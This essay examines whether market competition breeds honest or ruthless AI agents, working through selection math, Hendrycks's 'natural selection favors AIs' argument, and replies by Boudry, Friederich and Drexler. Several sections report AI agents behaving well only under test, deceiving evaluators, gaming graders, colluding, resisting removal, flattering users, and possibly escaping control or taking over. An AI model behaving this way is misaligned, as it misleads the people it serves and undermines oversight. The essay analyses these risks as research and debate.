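# Will competitive deployment select AI agents for cooperation or for ruthlessness?

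## What it means for a market to select AI agents

An AI agent is a software system, now usually running on a large language model, that carries out tasks on someone's behalf with little supervision. Many of these tasks are commercial, such as comparing products, placing orders, negotiating prices and trading shares. Some agents earn more than others, and people copy the ones that earn more, so the mix of agents in use changes over time. Economists, biologists and AI researchers disagree about whether that change favours honest agents, dishonest ones, or neither consistently.

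Suppose Ana and Ben each own an agent that buys second-hand bicycles for resale. Ana's agent tells sellers the truth about the other bicycles on offer. Ben's agent makes up a cheaper rival offer whenever it expects the bluff to lower the price. After a month Ben's agent has earned more, so their friends copy his set-up. This can happen even if nobody likes lying. The friends looked only at the profit and may not even know about the bluffs.

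The two agents differ in disposition, meaning a lasting tendency to act in a certain way. A disposition can come from the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), its system prompt (standing instructions it receives before any task) or the orders of its owner, the person or firm that deploys the agent and takes its profits. A cooperative agent keeps agreements, tells the truth and forgoes gains that would harm others more than they benefit it. A ruthless agent deceives, exploits or harms others whenever it expects to gain by it. Many agents will fall in between. The fitness of a type of agent is the growth rate of its copies or of the wealth it controls. Selection is the change in a population that follows when people copy, fund or keep some types more than others.

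Arguments about this process often fail to distinguish between rational, profitable and prosocial agents, though an agent can be one without being the others. A rational agent pursues its goals consistently, given what it believes. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites experiments in which language models chose much as textbook economic agents would, as well as later work that questions whether the models have stable preferences. It adds that even the developer of an optimising agent cannot be sure what it is optimising, so a perfectly rational agent may lose its owner money. A profitable agent brings in more than it costs, perhaps through luck or because a false belief happens to make it bargain hard. A prosocial agent leaves other people better off on balance. Ben's friends copied on profit alone. Whether their copying also spread rationality or prosociality depends on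 how each correlates with profit, and the two correlations may differ in strength or even in sign.

AI agents so far handle very little retail spending. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday of 2025, about 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments it processed over those days. Poor results may be one reason. When Visa sent 22 agents shopping for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion, according to *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026). The same article reports that 54% of adults had used AI for some shopping task, while 23% trusted it to handle a transaction. Investors seem more willing to use agents. In September 2026 the brokerage Robinhood began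 offering trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers, and *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 of them had already opened accounts for agents through an earlier, more technical tool.

### Conditions and channels

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions a population needs to evolve by natural selection: variation (individuals differ), differential success (different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates) and heredity (offspring resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce). Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance. Cultural transmission would serve as well as genes, and so would pasting a system prompt from another owner, which copies it almost exactly.

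Lewontin's conditions do not require scarcity either. In his example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and selection occurs if one divides faster than the other. The market for AI agents is growing, so a ruthless type could take it over without any honest agent going bankrupt, as long as the ruthless type's copies multiplied faster. Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that natural selection would favour selfish AI systems, expected AI systems to meet Lewontin's conditions eventually. In commerce, they can do so through three channels.

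Customers select AI agents by choosing which products to use. In a demonstration that Roberts watched, a Robinhood user picked one of three models from the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic to run the agent, and a model that disappoints will presumably lose users to the others. But customers can select only for differences they notice, and they may not notice much. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents running on the company's Claude models bought and sold real belongings for 69 of its employees. In two of the four runs, the researchers assigned some people the strong model Opus 4.5 and others the weaker Haiku 4.5. Opus got $2.68 more for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku, which suggests that customer choice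 in that office would have selected only weakly for better bargaining.

Owners and developers also directly copy the prompts, settings and models that did well and drop the rest. They usually make small changes as they copy, which adds variation. When people do the choosing, they may reject a profitable agent because they dislike its conduct, as a breeder rejects a dog that bites, though how far they will do this is disputed.

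The remaining channel is capital. A Robinhood agent trades from a dedicated account, within limits that its user sets. A user who likes the results can raise the limits, and any profit left in the account automatically gives the agent more to trade with. That type of agent then has more weight in the market because it controls more money, even though no new copy has been made.

### Selection, learning and training

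Selection on its own changes how many agents there are of each kind but leaves each agent as it was. Other processes change an individual agent or model and don't need a population. An agent may change its own behaviour, for example by rewriting its instructions after it loses a contract, as agents did in a bidding arena that Zonghao Ying and colleagues built in 2026. Or a developer may train the model by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect a score and then adjusts all the weights to improve that score.

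*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to isolate selection. Twenty agents, all running on the same Claude model and differing only in their system prompts, answered arithmetic problems for an artificial currency. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. The agents never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds. Even so, the populations changed substantially over 25 rounds, in directions that depended on the payment rule. Finding no scheming in any individual agent therefore does little to predict how a population of them will change.

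Outside the laboratory, market selection and training mix. A developer who sees a rival's agent winning customers may use gradient descent to train the next model to resemble it, so customers' choices determine which agent is copied.

### The arithmetic

Selection among types follows a simple rule, which evolutionary game theorists call the replicator rule:

new share = old share × fitness ÷ average fitness

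Suppose that half of all bicycle-buying agents are ruthless, like Ben's, and that for every 100 of them this month there will be 120 next month, while the honest ones merely hold their numbers. The fitnesses are 1.2 and 1.0 and the average is 1.1, so the ruthless share goes from 50% to 0.5 × 1.2 ÷ 1.1, or 54.5%. If the gap persisted, the share would reach 86% after ten months and 97% after twenty. (The numbers are made up. Nobody has measured these fitnesses.)

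George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, found a more general expression that works for the average of any trait. When copies are exact, it reads:

change in average trait = Cov(fitness, trait) ÷ average fitness

Cov stands for covariance, which is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to be fitter and negative if they tend to be less fit. If a ruthless agent scores 1 and an honest one scores 0, the average trait is the ruthless share. The covariance is the average of fitness times trait, which is 0.6, minus average fitness times average trait, which is 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55. Dividing the difference, 0.05, by the average fitness of 1.1 gives 0.045, the same rise of four and a half points as before.

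The full equation has a second term, for transmission, which covers systematic differences between parents and their copies. If every new version of a model were a little more honest than the one it replaced, this term would include the change, which could cancel the effect of selection against honesty. The term also includes changes from learning and retraining. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that the equation is an identity, which follows from the definitions of its terms and predicts nothing by itself. The covariance may also be different in the next generation.

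Setting transmission aside, whether competition breeds ruthlessness depends on the sign of the covariance between ruthlessness and fitness, which can differ from market to market. Suppose bicycle sellers begin to check rival offers and turn bluffers away, so that the fitness of the ruthless type drops to 0.9. By the same formula, its share now falls from 50% to 47.4%. In some markets the covariance may be close to zero. Anthropic found that participants who told their agents to bargain aggressively were no more likely to sell an item. They also didn't sell for significantly more, once the researchers adjusted for higher asking prices, or pay less when buying. But the study covered only one week of trading among colleagues, and the aggression consisted of tactics like opening with a low offer, which are milder than fraud.

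Gardner also shows that the covariance equals the slope of fitness on the trait multiplied by the trait's variance, so selection requires variation in the trait. If only 1% of agents are ruthless, the fitness gap that moved their share by four and a half points moves it by only 0.2 points, and if every owner runs an identical agent, the share does not change.

### Traits that change without anyone rewarding them

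Under Price's formula, a trait can change under selection because it is correlated with fitness, even if it does not cause fitness. A correlated trait is one that changes because it accompanies another trait that the market rewards. The experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues contains an example. In one version of their market, agents paid a heavy fine for each wrong answer, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In another, there was no fine for wrong answers, and agents paid for each token (a word or piece of a word) they produced. Token use fell by about half. Accuracy also fell, from 37% to 10%, although accuracy was not part of the payment rule.

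Language models do arithmetic better when they write out the steps. Across the 1,751 agents in the study, token use and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82. Agents that used fewer tokens were fitter but less accurate, so the covariance between fitness and accuracy was negative. By the final rounds, the prompts contained lines that discouraged writing out the steps, such as "You are a silent calculator".

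In a neutral version of the experiment, which removed agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The change was not statistically significant with ten runs, but the model that reworded the prompts may have tended to make them more elaborate, which would be a transmission effect in Price's sense. If so, the collapse in the token market happened even though rewording tended to raise accuracy.

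Selecting agents for other traits can also select for or against honesty. An agent that volunteers the faults in what it sells may take longer to close a deal, in which case owners who reward speed would unintentionally select against candour. If the agents that keep their promises also track orders carefully, owners who reward reliability will select for some honesty too. Reasoning about incentives alone cannot show which of these correlations hold, because that depends on the models.

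### Cooperation, and with whom

Fitness can also depend on which other agents are in the market. Hadfield and Koh point out that an agent's value to its buyer depends on which agents other people have bought, since one type may work well with its own kind while another does well by exploiting the first. The standard model of such exploitation is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents who will never meet again agree on a swap, and each must decide whether to deliver before knowing whether the other has. The payoffs below, again invented, are those of the agent whose choice is on the left.

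| | Other agent delivers | Other agent cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 3 | 0 |
| Cheat | 5 | 1 |

An agent earns more by cheating, whatever the other does, yet two cheats get 1 each where two honest traders would have got 3 each. If agents meet at random and half of them are honest, the honest ones average 1.5 and the cheats 3. Under the replicator rule, the honest share then falls to a third in one round. As selection continues, the honest share keeps falling and average earnings drop each round, towards 1.

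This result assumes that the agents meet only once and anonymously. Repeated dealings change the payoffs, and so does a reputation that follows a cheat to the next deal. Hadfield and Koh, citing work by Moshe Tennenholtz, add that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium even in a one-shot game if software agents can read each other's source code. For instance, a program might deliver only to exact copies of itself and cheat everyone else, so that an agent would gain nothing by running a different program to exploit it.

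A market has more parties than the game's two. An agent can be cooperative towards its customers, its rivals, its owner or the public, and these often conflict. Two sellers' agents that keep prices high together are cooperating in the game theorist's sense, but economists call it collusion. Buyers typically lose more than the sellers gain, because some who would have bought at the lower price now go without, so neither seller's agent is cooperative as defined above. Ben's agent serves Ben faithfully but cheats the people who sell it bicycles. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility of a shopping agent biased towards one marketplace, which may treat every merchant there well but fail the person it shops for. Roberts imagines trading agents that confer with one another and move together into or out of an asset. Each might be doing exactly what its owner asked, while everyone else who held the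 asset bore the resulting volatility.

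## The view that competition selects for ruthless agents

People who expect competition to favour ruthless agents, and many who doubt it, usually start from an argument by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI systems will meet the conditions for natural selection and that competition will push firms to hand decisions to the most effective agents. Hendrycks expects that those agents will tend to deceive people, seek power and have weak moral constraints. Even if only some developers build less altruistic agents, he expects those agents to outcompete the altruistic ones.

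### From competition to weak constraints

Hendrycks easily shows that AI could satisfy Lewontin's conditions. Companies will give their agents different goals and rules, which supplies variation. There is heredity even when a developer trains a new model from scratch, because the developer reuses the architecture, data and training environments that worked before.

Meeting these conditions proves little about ruthlessness by itself, though. Hendrycks lists musical genres, car designs and legal systems among the things that evolve in this sense, and he suggests that fairer legal systems tend to survive. He argues that AI differs because AI systems can act flexibly and on their own, and because selection among them could be intense. He expects many varied systems to face heavy economic and military competition, and new generations to arrive far faster than those of any animal.

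In his story, firms give up control gradually, and those that refuse fall behind. At first people check what the AI produces. After months without a correction, they drop the checks to save money. They also replace narrow instructions with open-ended ones, such as "plan a new marketing campaign". Open-ended work requires giving the AI more access to bank accounts and other AI systems, and eventually control over hiring and firing.

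Hendrycks cites the history of the field as evidence. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep learning later produced much stronger systems, which developers adopted even though nobody fully understands them. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance. It is weak evidence that they will give up honesty for it, since a model's transparency doesn't determine whether it is honest. Wahba reported that shoppers have been slow to trust AI with their money.

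The part of the argument that bears most directly on dispositions is about options. Hendrycks compares an agent under the rule "never break the law" with one whose rule amounts to "don't get caught", or to breaking the law whenever the profits exceed the likely fines. The lax agent can do everything the strict one can, plus a few other things. It may seldom use the extra options, but it gains on the occasions when one of them pays, and the rest of the time it can behave exactly as the strict agent does. If S is the set of actions open to the strict agent and L the larger set open to the lax one, then

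best profit available in L ≥ best profit available in S

because every action in S is also in L.

Suppose a bluff by Ben's bicycle-buying agent would gain him $20, and exposure would cost him $100. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, the expected cost is $10 and the agent bluffs. If the chance is three in ten, the expected cost is $30 and the agent tells the truth, as Ana's honest agent would. Ben's agent never does worse on average than Ana's, provided it estimates the risk correctly and sellers offer both agents the same terms.

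The owners and customers who decide which agents spread can be fooled too, so an agent that only appears useful may do as well as one that is. Developers face the same problem in training, because rewarding a model for answers that people judge to be true also rewards false answers that people believe. Hendrycks adds that agents that are hard to switch off will tend to accumulate. An agent that has become part of a firm's daily operations is more likely to be running a year later than one that is easy to remove, even if neither has any goal of surviving.

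Testing does not reliably remove ruthless agents, because an agent that behaves well only during tests will pass, and its developer will copy it along with the honest ones. Hendrycks cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who observed that societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because aggressive people restrain themselves when punishment is likely. Volkswagen similarly used software that lowered its cars' emissions during official tests.

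*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) formalises part of this reasoning. In its model, each program designs its own successors, and people decide how much computing power to give them, which sets the program's fitness. Average fitness need not rise, since a program may design successors worse than itself. But if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of exact copies, the population concentrates on the highest fitness that any reachable program has. When fitness is the sum of a program's real capability and the extra credit it gets by deceiving its human evaluators, selection favours both, so an honest program that is as capable as possible loses to an equally capable one that also exaggerates.

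The theorem can't settle the dispute because it assumes the disputed point, that deception adds to fitness. It does show that selecting for capability won't remove deception by itself. In a related result, Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, modelled beliefs whose test scores differ from their real effects and found that repeated alignment testing can spread deceptive beliefs through a whole population. Harris suggests rewarding programs for objective results instead of human approval. That would remove the reward for fooling a judge, but other problems would remain. Pilgrim and colleagues' token market used a purely objective payment rule and still produced agents that made arithmetic errors.

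A developer can create the same incentive without any market. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined the board of its foundation, gave three lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the opening, in which he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that part of the worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for actually helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano also said that systems can notice a test and already adjust to what they believe the evaluator is looking for, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026). *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarizes his view that better graders would help, but only for the next few generations of models.

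In Price's equation, this worry mainly concerns the transmission term. Each new model might be more inclined to game its evaluators than the last, whatever customers preferred. If every model on sale had this trait to the same degree, customers could not select against it.

### Cooperation that leaves people out

Evolution has also produced a great deal of cooperation, from vampire bats that feed hungry neighbours to ants that never reproduce. Hendrycks accepts that it may also produce cooperation among AI systems, but he doubts that this cooperation would extend to humans once the systems are far more capable than people.

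Biologists explain much animal altruism by kinship. Under Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, a gene for helping relatives spreads if

relatedness × benefit to the recipient > cost to the helper

Two agents running on the same model are nearly identical, so an agent that gave up a sale to help the other might still spread the disposition they share. The relatedness between a person and an AI system is roughly zero, so under Hamilton's rule, selection would not favour an AI that made sacrifices for a person, even if the person benefited enormously. Hendrycks therefore expects kin selection to make AI systems favour one another over people.

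Reciprocity doesn't require kinship, but each side must have something to offer. Hendrycks grants that AI systems could gain by dealing fairly with people while the two are about equally capable, but he thinks those gains would later become too small to matter. Similarly, he says, humans rarely cooperate with ravens because ravens have little to offer them.

Group selection has a similar limit. A group of cooperators can outcompete a group of cheats, but a mixed group of humans and AI systems would lose to a group of AI systems alone unless the humans contributed something. Competition between groups can also make them hostile to outsiders, as it has among chimpanzees. Hendrycks also doesn't trust very intelligent systems to become decent through reasoning. That would protect people only if the systems could discover moral truths by reasoning and acted on them, and if those truths were good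 for humans.

Hendrycks thinks institutions are more promising. People in early societies banded together against anyone who tried to dominate them, and he proposes that AI systems and humans could form a similar coalition against any system that seeks power. He also wants governments to regulate AI roughly as they regulate aviation. But the coalition works only while no member is stronger than all the others combined, and it would be disastrous if its AI members colluded against the human ones. Designers could try to prevent this by making AI systems depend on human wellbeing, but systems that escaped this dependence could be more efficient and might spread.

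Much of this concerns a future in which people have little left to trade. At present, people own the accounts, pay for the computing power and decide which agents to run, so an agent that serves them well has much to gain. But the distinction between cooperating with AI systems and cooperating with humans already matters, because buyers' and sellers' agents could keep every promise they made to one another while misleading the people on both sides. An experiment in which agents treat each other fairly therefore provides little evidence about how they would treat a customer.

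Selfishness, Hendrycks's term for what evolves, is also broader than ruthlessness. He applies it to behaviour that spreads an AI system's own information, often to others' detriment, with or without intent. One of his examples is an AI system that automates a task and leaves a worker jobless. A bookkeeping agent that replaced ten bookkeepers would count as selfish in this sense even if it never lied. In a 2026 paper in *Philosophy of Science*, Ramsey and Tao accept that evolving AI is dangerous but deny that selfishness is the source of the danger. If they are right, competition could be dangerous without favouring ruthless agents.

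### Breeders and ecosystems

Hendrycks treats nearly all commercial AI development as natural selection, because competition constrains what people choose. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, April 2026) distinguishes between two scenarios, a distinction Hendrycks considers unproductive. In the breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control which systems reproduce. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and no human controls reproduction.

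Breeding of this kind is already common. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, a critic of the paper, describes several examples in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. Since the 1960s, researchers have used genetic algorithms, which repeatedly vary and select candidate solutions. Developers now apply the same method to prompts and whole models. One recent system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version and tests the result on programming tasks. Müller and colleagues think such work is moving towards the ecosystem scenario, but Boudry disagrees because people still choose the tests.

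Their evidence about ecosystems comes from simulations such as Tierra, in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time without anyone choosing among them. The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* recounts how parasites evolved that exploited other programs, followed by hosts that resisted them and then hyperparasites that exploited the parasites. No programmer designed these strategies. This is good evidence that digital evolution can produce exploitation, and that exploitation takes very little intelligence. It is less informative about shopping agents, because Tierra's programs had no owners to answer to or customers to lose.

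In the ecosystem scenario, Müller and colleagues expect selfish replicators that exploit and deceive others and divert resources that people need. Such systems need not be cleverer than people, since even the rabies virus, which has no brain, manipulates its hosts, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. In the breeding scenario, they expect that breeders will at first get the traits they reward. But while breeding a cow for more milk doesn't make it better at outwitting a farmer, AI developers breed for intelligence, which could make systems better at deceiving the people who select them and at escaping their control. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the three researchers add that breeders judge complex systems by their behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

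Attempts at control can make matters worse if they are incomplete, much as antibiotics breed resistant bacteria. Suppose that one rogue program in a thousand is good at hiding. Each clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary programs but only half of the hidden ones, and between clean-ups both kinds copy themselves at the same rate. The replicator rule puts the hidden type at about 5% of the survivors after one clean-up, 71% after two and 99% after three. (These numbers, too, are invented.)

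When a trading platform bans agents that it catches lying, it removes clumsy liars and leaves skilful ones, just as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. But the ban also leaves the honest agents, which it was never meant to remove. The analogy with antibiotics therefore doesn't establish whether the skilful liars will take over, because that depends on whether they earn more than the honest agents.

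Present markets for AI agents are closer to breeding than to Tierra, since people choose which agents to run. Müller and colleagues reply that there are many breeders with different aims. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they note that a developer may select for docility while platforms select for engagement, attackers for offensive ability, and markets for speed of release over safety. A trait that one stage of selection removes may return at the next. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), Boudry and Friederich object that people who can plan ahead may well select against selfishness, even in a ruthless market.

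### Values that nobody chose to give up

Competition might also make agents less honest even if nobody deliberately selects for dishonesty. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls a future "evolutionary" if competition between actors leads to an outcome that almost no one would have chosen. The main historical example is agriculture. Farming yielded more food from a given area than foraging, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over land. Foragers had to move, die or take up farming. Farming therefore spread without anyone deciding that humanity should live this way, even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than foragers.

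Something similar could happen to a business norm. Suppose every letting agency in a town would like its AI agent to mention damp in a flat, but those whose agents do so lose landlords to those whose agents don't. One by one, the agencies delete the instruction to mention it. They end up with a practice they would all have voted against, and this can happen even if no agency prefers dishonesty for its own sake.

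Assadi sees two ways for such changes to last. A practice may remain advantageous indefinitely, or competition may alter what the competitors value, so that nobody later wants to reverse the change. Digital minds would be especially susceptible to the second process because their makers could easily copy and edit them. They might become more focused on their jobs, or more afraid of doing them badly, and lose goals that did not help them compete. Hendrycks describes an extreme case in which AI systems can edit their own goals, and those that value anything besides their own spread lose to those that value nothing else.

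Assadi does not assume that an unchosen future would be bad, and gives good reason to doubt that competition always erodes values this quickly. Many countries, for example, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably make those countries somewhat less competitive. Their wealth allows them to make such choices. Technology also changes so fast that the conditions favouring a practice may disappear before it spreads everywhere. Assadi suspects that neither protection will last forever, and thinks a world government, strong coordination between states or a strong military advantage for defenders could replace them.

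The point about speed also applies to AI agents. A ruthless type may need many months to take over a market, and a new model or a change in a platform's rules could reverse its advantage before then.

### Whether ruthlessness pays

The argument depends most on the premise that ruthlessness raises fitness in the markets where people deploy agents. Hendrycks could be right that selection will be intense and that firms will delegate almost everything, but if honest agents earned more than ruthless ones, intense selection would make honest agents common sooner.

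Hendrycks supports the premise with the argument about options and with examples from nature and business, such as lions that kill their rivals' cubs. He doesn't measure any market. The examples show that ruthlessness sometimes succeeds, which few people would deny. The argument about options is more general, but it leaves out one kind of penalty. A lax agent can avoid being penalized for cheating by telling the truth whenever the risk is too high, but it can't avoid penalties from traders who know it is the kind of agent that might cheat.

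Suppose Ben's agent can safely bluff on one bicycle in ten and saves $20 each time, an average of $2 per bicycle. If sellers can tell from reviews, or from the name of the model, which agents bluff, they may protect themselves by charging those agents $3 more. Ben's agent then pays an average of $1 more per bicycle than Ana's, even though it told the truth in nine deals out of ten. If sellers can't tell the two agents apart, they quote both the same price, and Ben's agent pays an average of $2 less per bicycle.

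## The view that competition selects for cooperative agents

Sellers who charge known bluffers more help decide which agents spread. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich base a general reply to Hendrycks on choices like this. In *The Selfish Machine*, they accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions and that the market for them is fiercely competitive. But people decide which systems to copy, and Boudry and Friederich expect them to pick docile systems over selfish ones.

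The paper concludes only that nobody has made a compelling case that markets will breed selfish AI, which is weaker than saying they will breed cooperative AI. Boudry goes further in his later essay, arguing that companies, regulators and consumers all press for obedient, helpful and cooperative systems, to the point of making them annoyingly timid and sycophantic.

### Degrees of natural selection

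Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who in 2009 proposed treating natural selection as a matter of degree. He places each population in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions are the features that make a process more or less like textbook evolution. They include how faithfully offspring copy their parents, how far success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck, and whether small changes in a type make only small changes to its fitness, which lets a population improve step by step. Some populations are marginal cases. An empire can outgrow its neighbours without anything that counts as offspring, and most computer viruses copy themselves but never vary.

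AI development differs considerably from textbook natural selection. Most animals inherit their genes only from their parents, whereas AI companies borrow ideas from rivals, especially where developers publish their models. Engineers also make large changes in a single step, with some understanding of what each change will do. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection has less influence as borrowing mixes the lines of descent. That may be right, but borrowing can spread bad traits as easily as good ones. For example, if Ana copied Ben's bargaining prompt to get its opening offers, she would get its bluffs too.

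Boudry and Friederich give most weight to whether an intelligent agent directs the evolutionary process. People can direct variation by designing the changes, or selection by choosing which variants to keep. Boudry and Friederich think directing selection matters more. A breeder who cannot control mutations can still produce gentle dogs by mating only the gentle ones.

Lewontin's conditions hold whether selection is directed or blind, so meeting them doesn't determine which traits will spread. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". They say he uses the broad one to show that AI systems will evolve, then draws conclusions about selfishness that hold only for blind selection. Hendrycks had set aside the distinction between directed and blind selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree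 with him about the biology, but think the distinction is crucial for predicting what AI systems will be like.

### Dogs and their breeders

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most choose their own mates. Dogs pass it more clearly, because for many breeds people killed the dogs that threatened them or kept those dogs from mating. This selection met all of Lewontin's conditions and produced a meek and obedient animal.

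Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are in the same position. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 made slightly altered copies of itself that competed in the wild. If developers try to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or of seeking dominance, those traits will lower a system's fitness, other things being equal.

Domestication in this sense does not make an animal or a machine safe, because the traits that emerge depend on what the breeder wants. Some breeders have deliberately bred vicious dogs, and such dogs sometimes attack their owners. An army that kept only its most lethal AI systems would also be domesticating them, since it would fully control which ones it copied.

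That concession matters a lot in commerce, because the person who chooses an agent is usually not the person it bargains against. Ben's agent is like a good guard dog, which is gentle with the family and fierce with strangers. The sellers it lies to can refuse to deal with it, but they have no say in whether Ben's friends copy it. Domestication is therefore a good reason to expect agents to be loyal to their owners, but a much weaker reason to expect them to be honest with everyone else.

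People who select AI agents may not know which traits they are selecting for. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder has a trait in mind, from unconscious selection, in which people keep their favourite animals and change the breed without planning to. Owners who copy the most profitable agent without reading its messages are selecting unconsciously. Boudry and Friederich's case for optimism is about selectors with foresight, so it is weaker when the selectors see only profits.

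Boudry considers the objection that AI has many breeders with different aims, and answers that domestication has nearly always worked this way. Thousands of people produced medieval crops and dog breeds with no central plan, and their different aims led to different breeds. He infers that a variety of breeders makes AI systems less likely to all converge on one selfish type. This is a fair point about AI in general, but it is less persuasive about trading and negotiating agents, because their owners mostly share the aim of making money.

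Boudry also grants that some people will breed AI systems for harmful purposes, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, but he attributes that harm to human intentions rather than blind evolution. An agent made ruthless on purpose is still ruthless, so this reply narrows the case against Hendrycks without showing that agents will be cooperative.

### Aeroplanes and reactors

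Competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Flying became much safer while airlines and manufacturers fought for market share, as Hendrycks acknowledges. Boudry and Friederich credit better physics and engineering, regulation, and passengers who cared about safety above all. An airline that neglected safety could lose its customers or go bankrupt. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly legal settlements that contributed to its collapse.

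Their other example is nuclear power, which became one of the safest energy sources, measured by deaths per unit of energy, even counting its accidents and waste. Early critics had predicted that firms racing to build cheap reactors would let safety standards slip. But the estimated frequency of reactor core damage, a standard safety indicator, also fell over the decades. Some analysts now think the industry's safety rules are excessive.

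Airlines and nuclear power support different conclusions about AI agents. Airline passengers are customers who may die if the product fails, so their choices punish unsafe airlines directly. People who live near a reactor may buy their electricity elsewhere, and they depend much more on regulators. A shopper whose own agent wastes money is like the passenger and can switch to another product. Someone cheated by another person's agent is more like the reactor's neighbour. The nuclear case suggests that rules and liability can protect such people where customer choice alone would not.

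Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate than either technology. Reactor regulators can focus on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, whereas AI could do harm in many ways that nobody can list in advance. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system with many uses will also face many kinds of testing, and they see no reason this should favour selfishness.

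They also concede that engineers understand reactors and aeroplanes far better than they understand deep learning, but answer that breeders managed for most of history without knowing about genes. Their example gives some cause for worry, though, because potato breeders often found that a new variety had turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. A breeder's ignorance lets in harmful traits that nobody chose, even though it doesn't make selection favour selfishness.

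### What training selects for

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, reached a similar view independently. *The Resource Frame* (Drexler, 2026) compares what selection acts on in nature and in AI development. In nature, it acts on whole organisms, so every animal descends from ancestors that survived long enough to reproduce. In AI development, it acts on parameters (the weights), architectures and training procedures. Developers keep a set of weights because it makes fewer errors on training tasks, and they keep a training procedure because it reliably yields useful models. They don't reward a particular system for continuing to exist in either case.

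Failure also has a different effect in training than in evolution, because gradient descent can use a poor set of weights to work out how to improve them, whereas an animal that dies before reproducing contributes nothing to the next generation. And many AI products are made up of several models that software starts for one task and then shuts down, so it is hard to say what would count as the surviving individual.

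Drexler concludes that AI systems do not acquire a basic drive to survive by default, and that their development resembles animal breeding more than evolution in the wild. He doesn't claim that they never pursue goals. Models learn from text by and about people who seek power and fear death, and they can reproduce those patterns in contexts that prompt them. He also lists reinforcement learning and companies' pursuit of profit among the conditions that could produce self-preserving behaviour.

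The argument counts against an innate survival instinct, but an agent can be ruthless without one. Ben's agent only needs a tendency to bluff when bluffing is advantageous, and it would bluff just as well if Ben deleted it every evening and started a fresh copy each morning.

Drexler worries more about systems that are too good at pleasing people. Developers select for what users appear to want, which may differ from what is good for them, as it has with social media feeds tuned for engagement. OpenAI ran into a version of this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt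 that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and withdrew it within days after a public outcry.

In this case, selection for user approval favoured a model that told people what they wanted to hear, and so was dishonest towards the customers whose choices are supposed to keep AI honest. The quick withdrawal is evidence for Boudry's side, since people noticed the flattery, disliked it and removed it. But flattery on that scale is easy to notice. A shopping agent that slightly overstated how good a deal it had found might win the same approval for much longer.

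### Deception and the limits of testing

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published their warning about evolvable AI in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. In July 2026 the journal published a letter from Boudry, condensed from his essay, and a reply. Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is and how far people can rely on breeding in the meantime.

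The April paper argued that breeding AI for intelligence could erode human control. Boudry answered that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. The example shows that skill alone doesn't bring a desire to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, while an agent that writes to people and spends money has many more ways to use its skill against someone.

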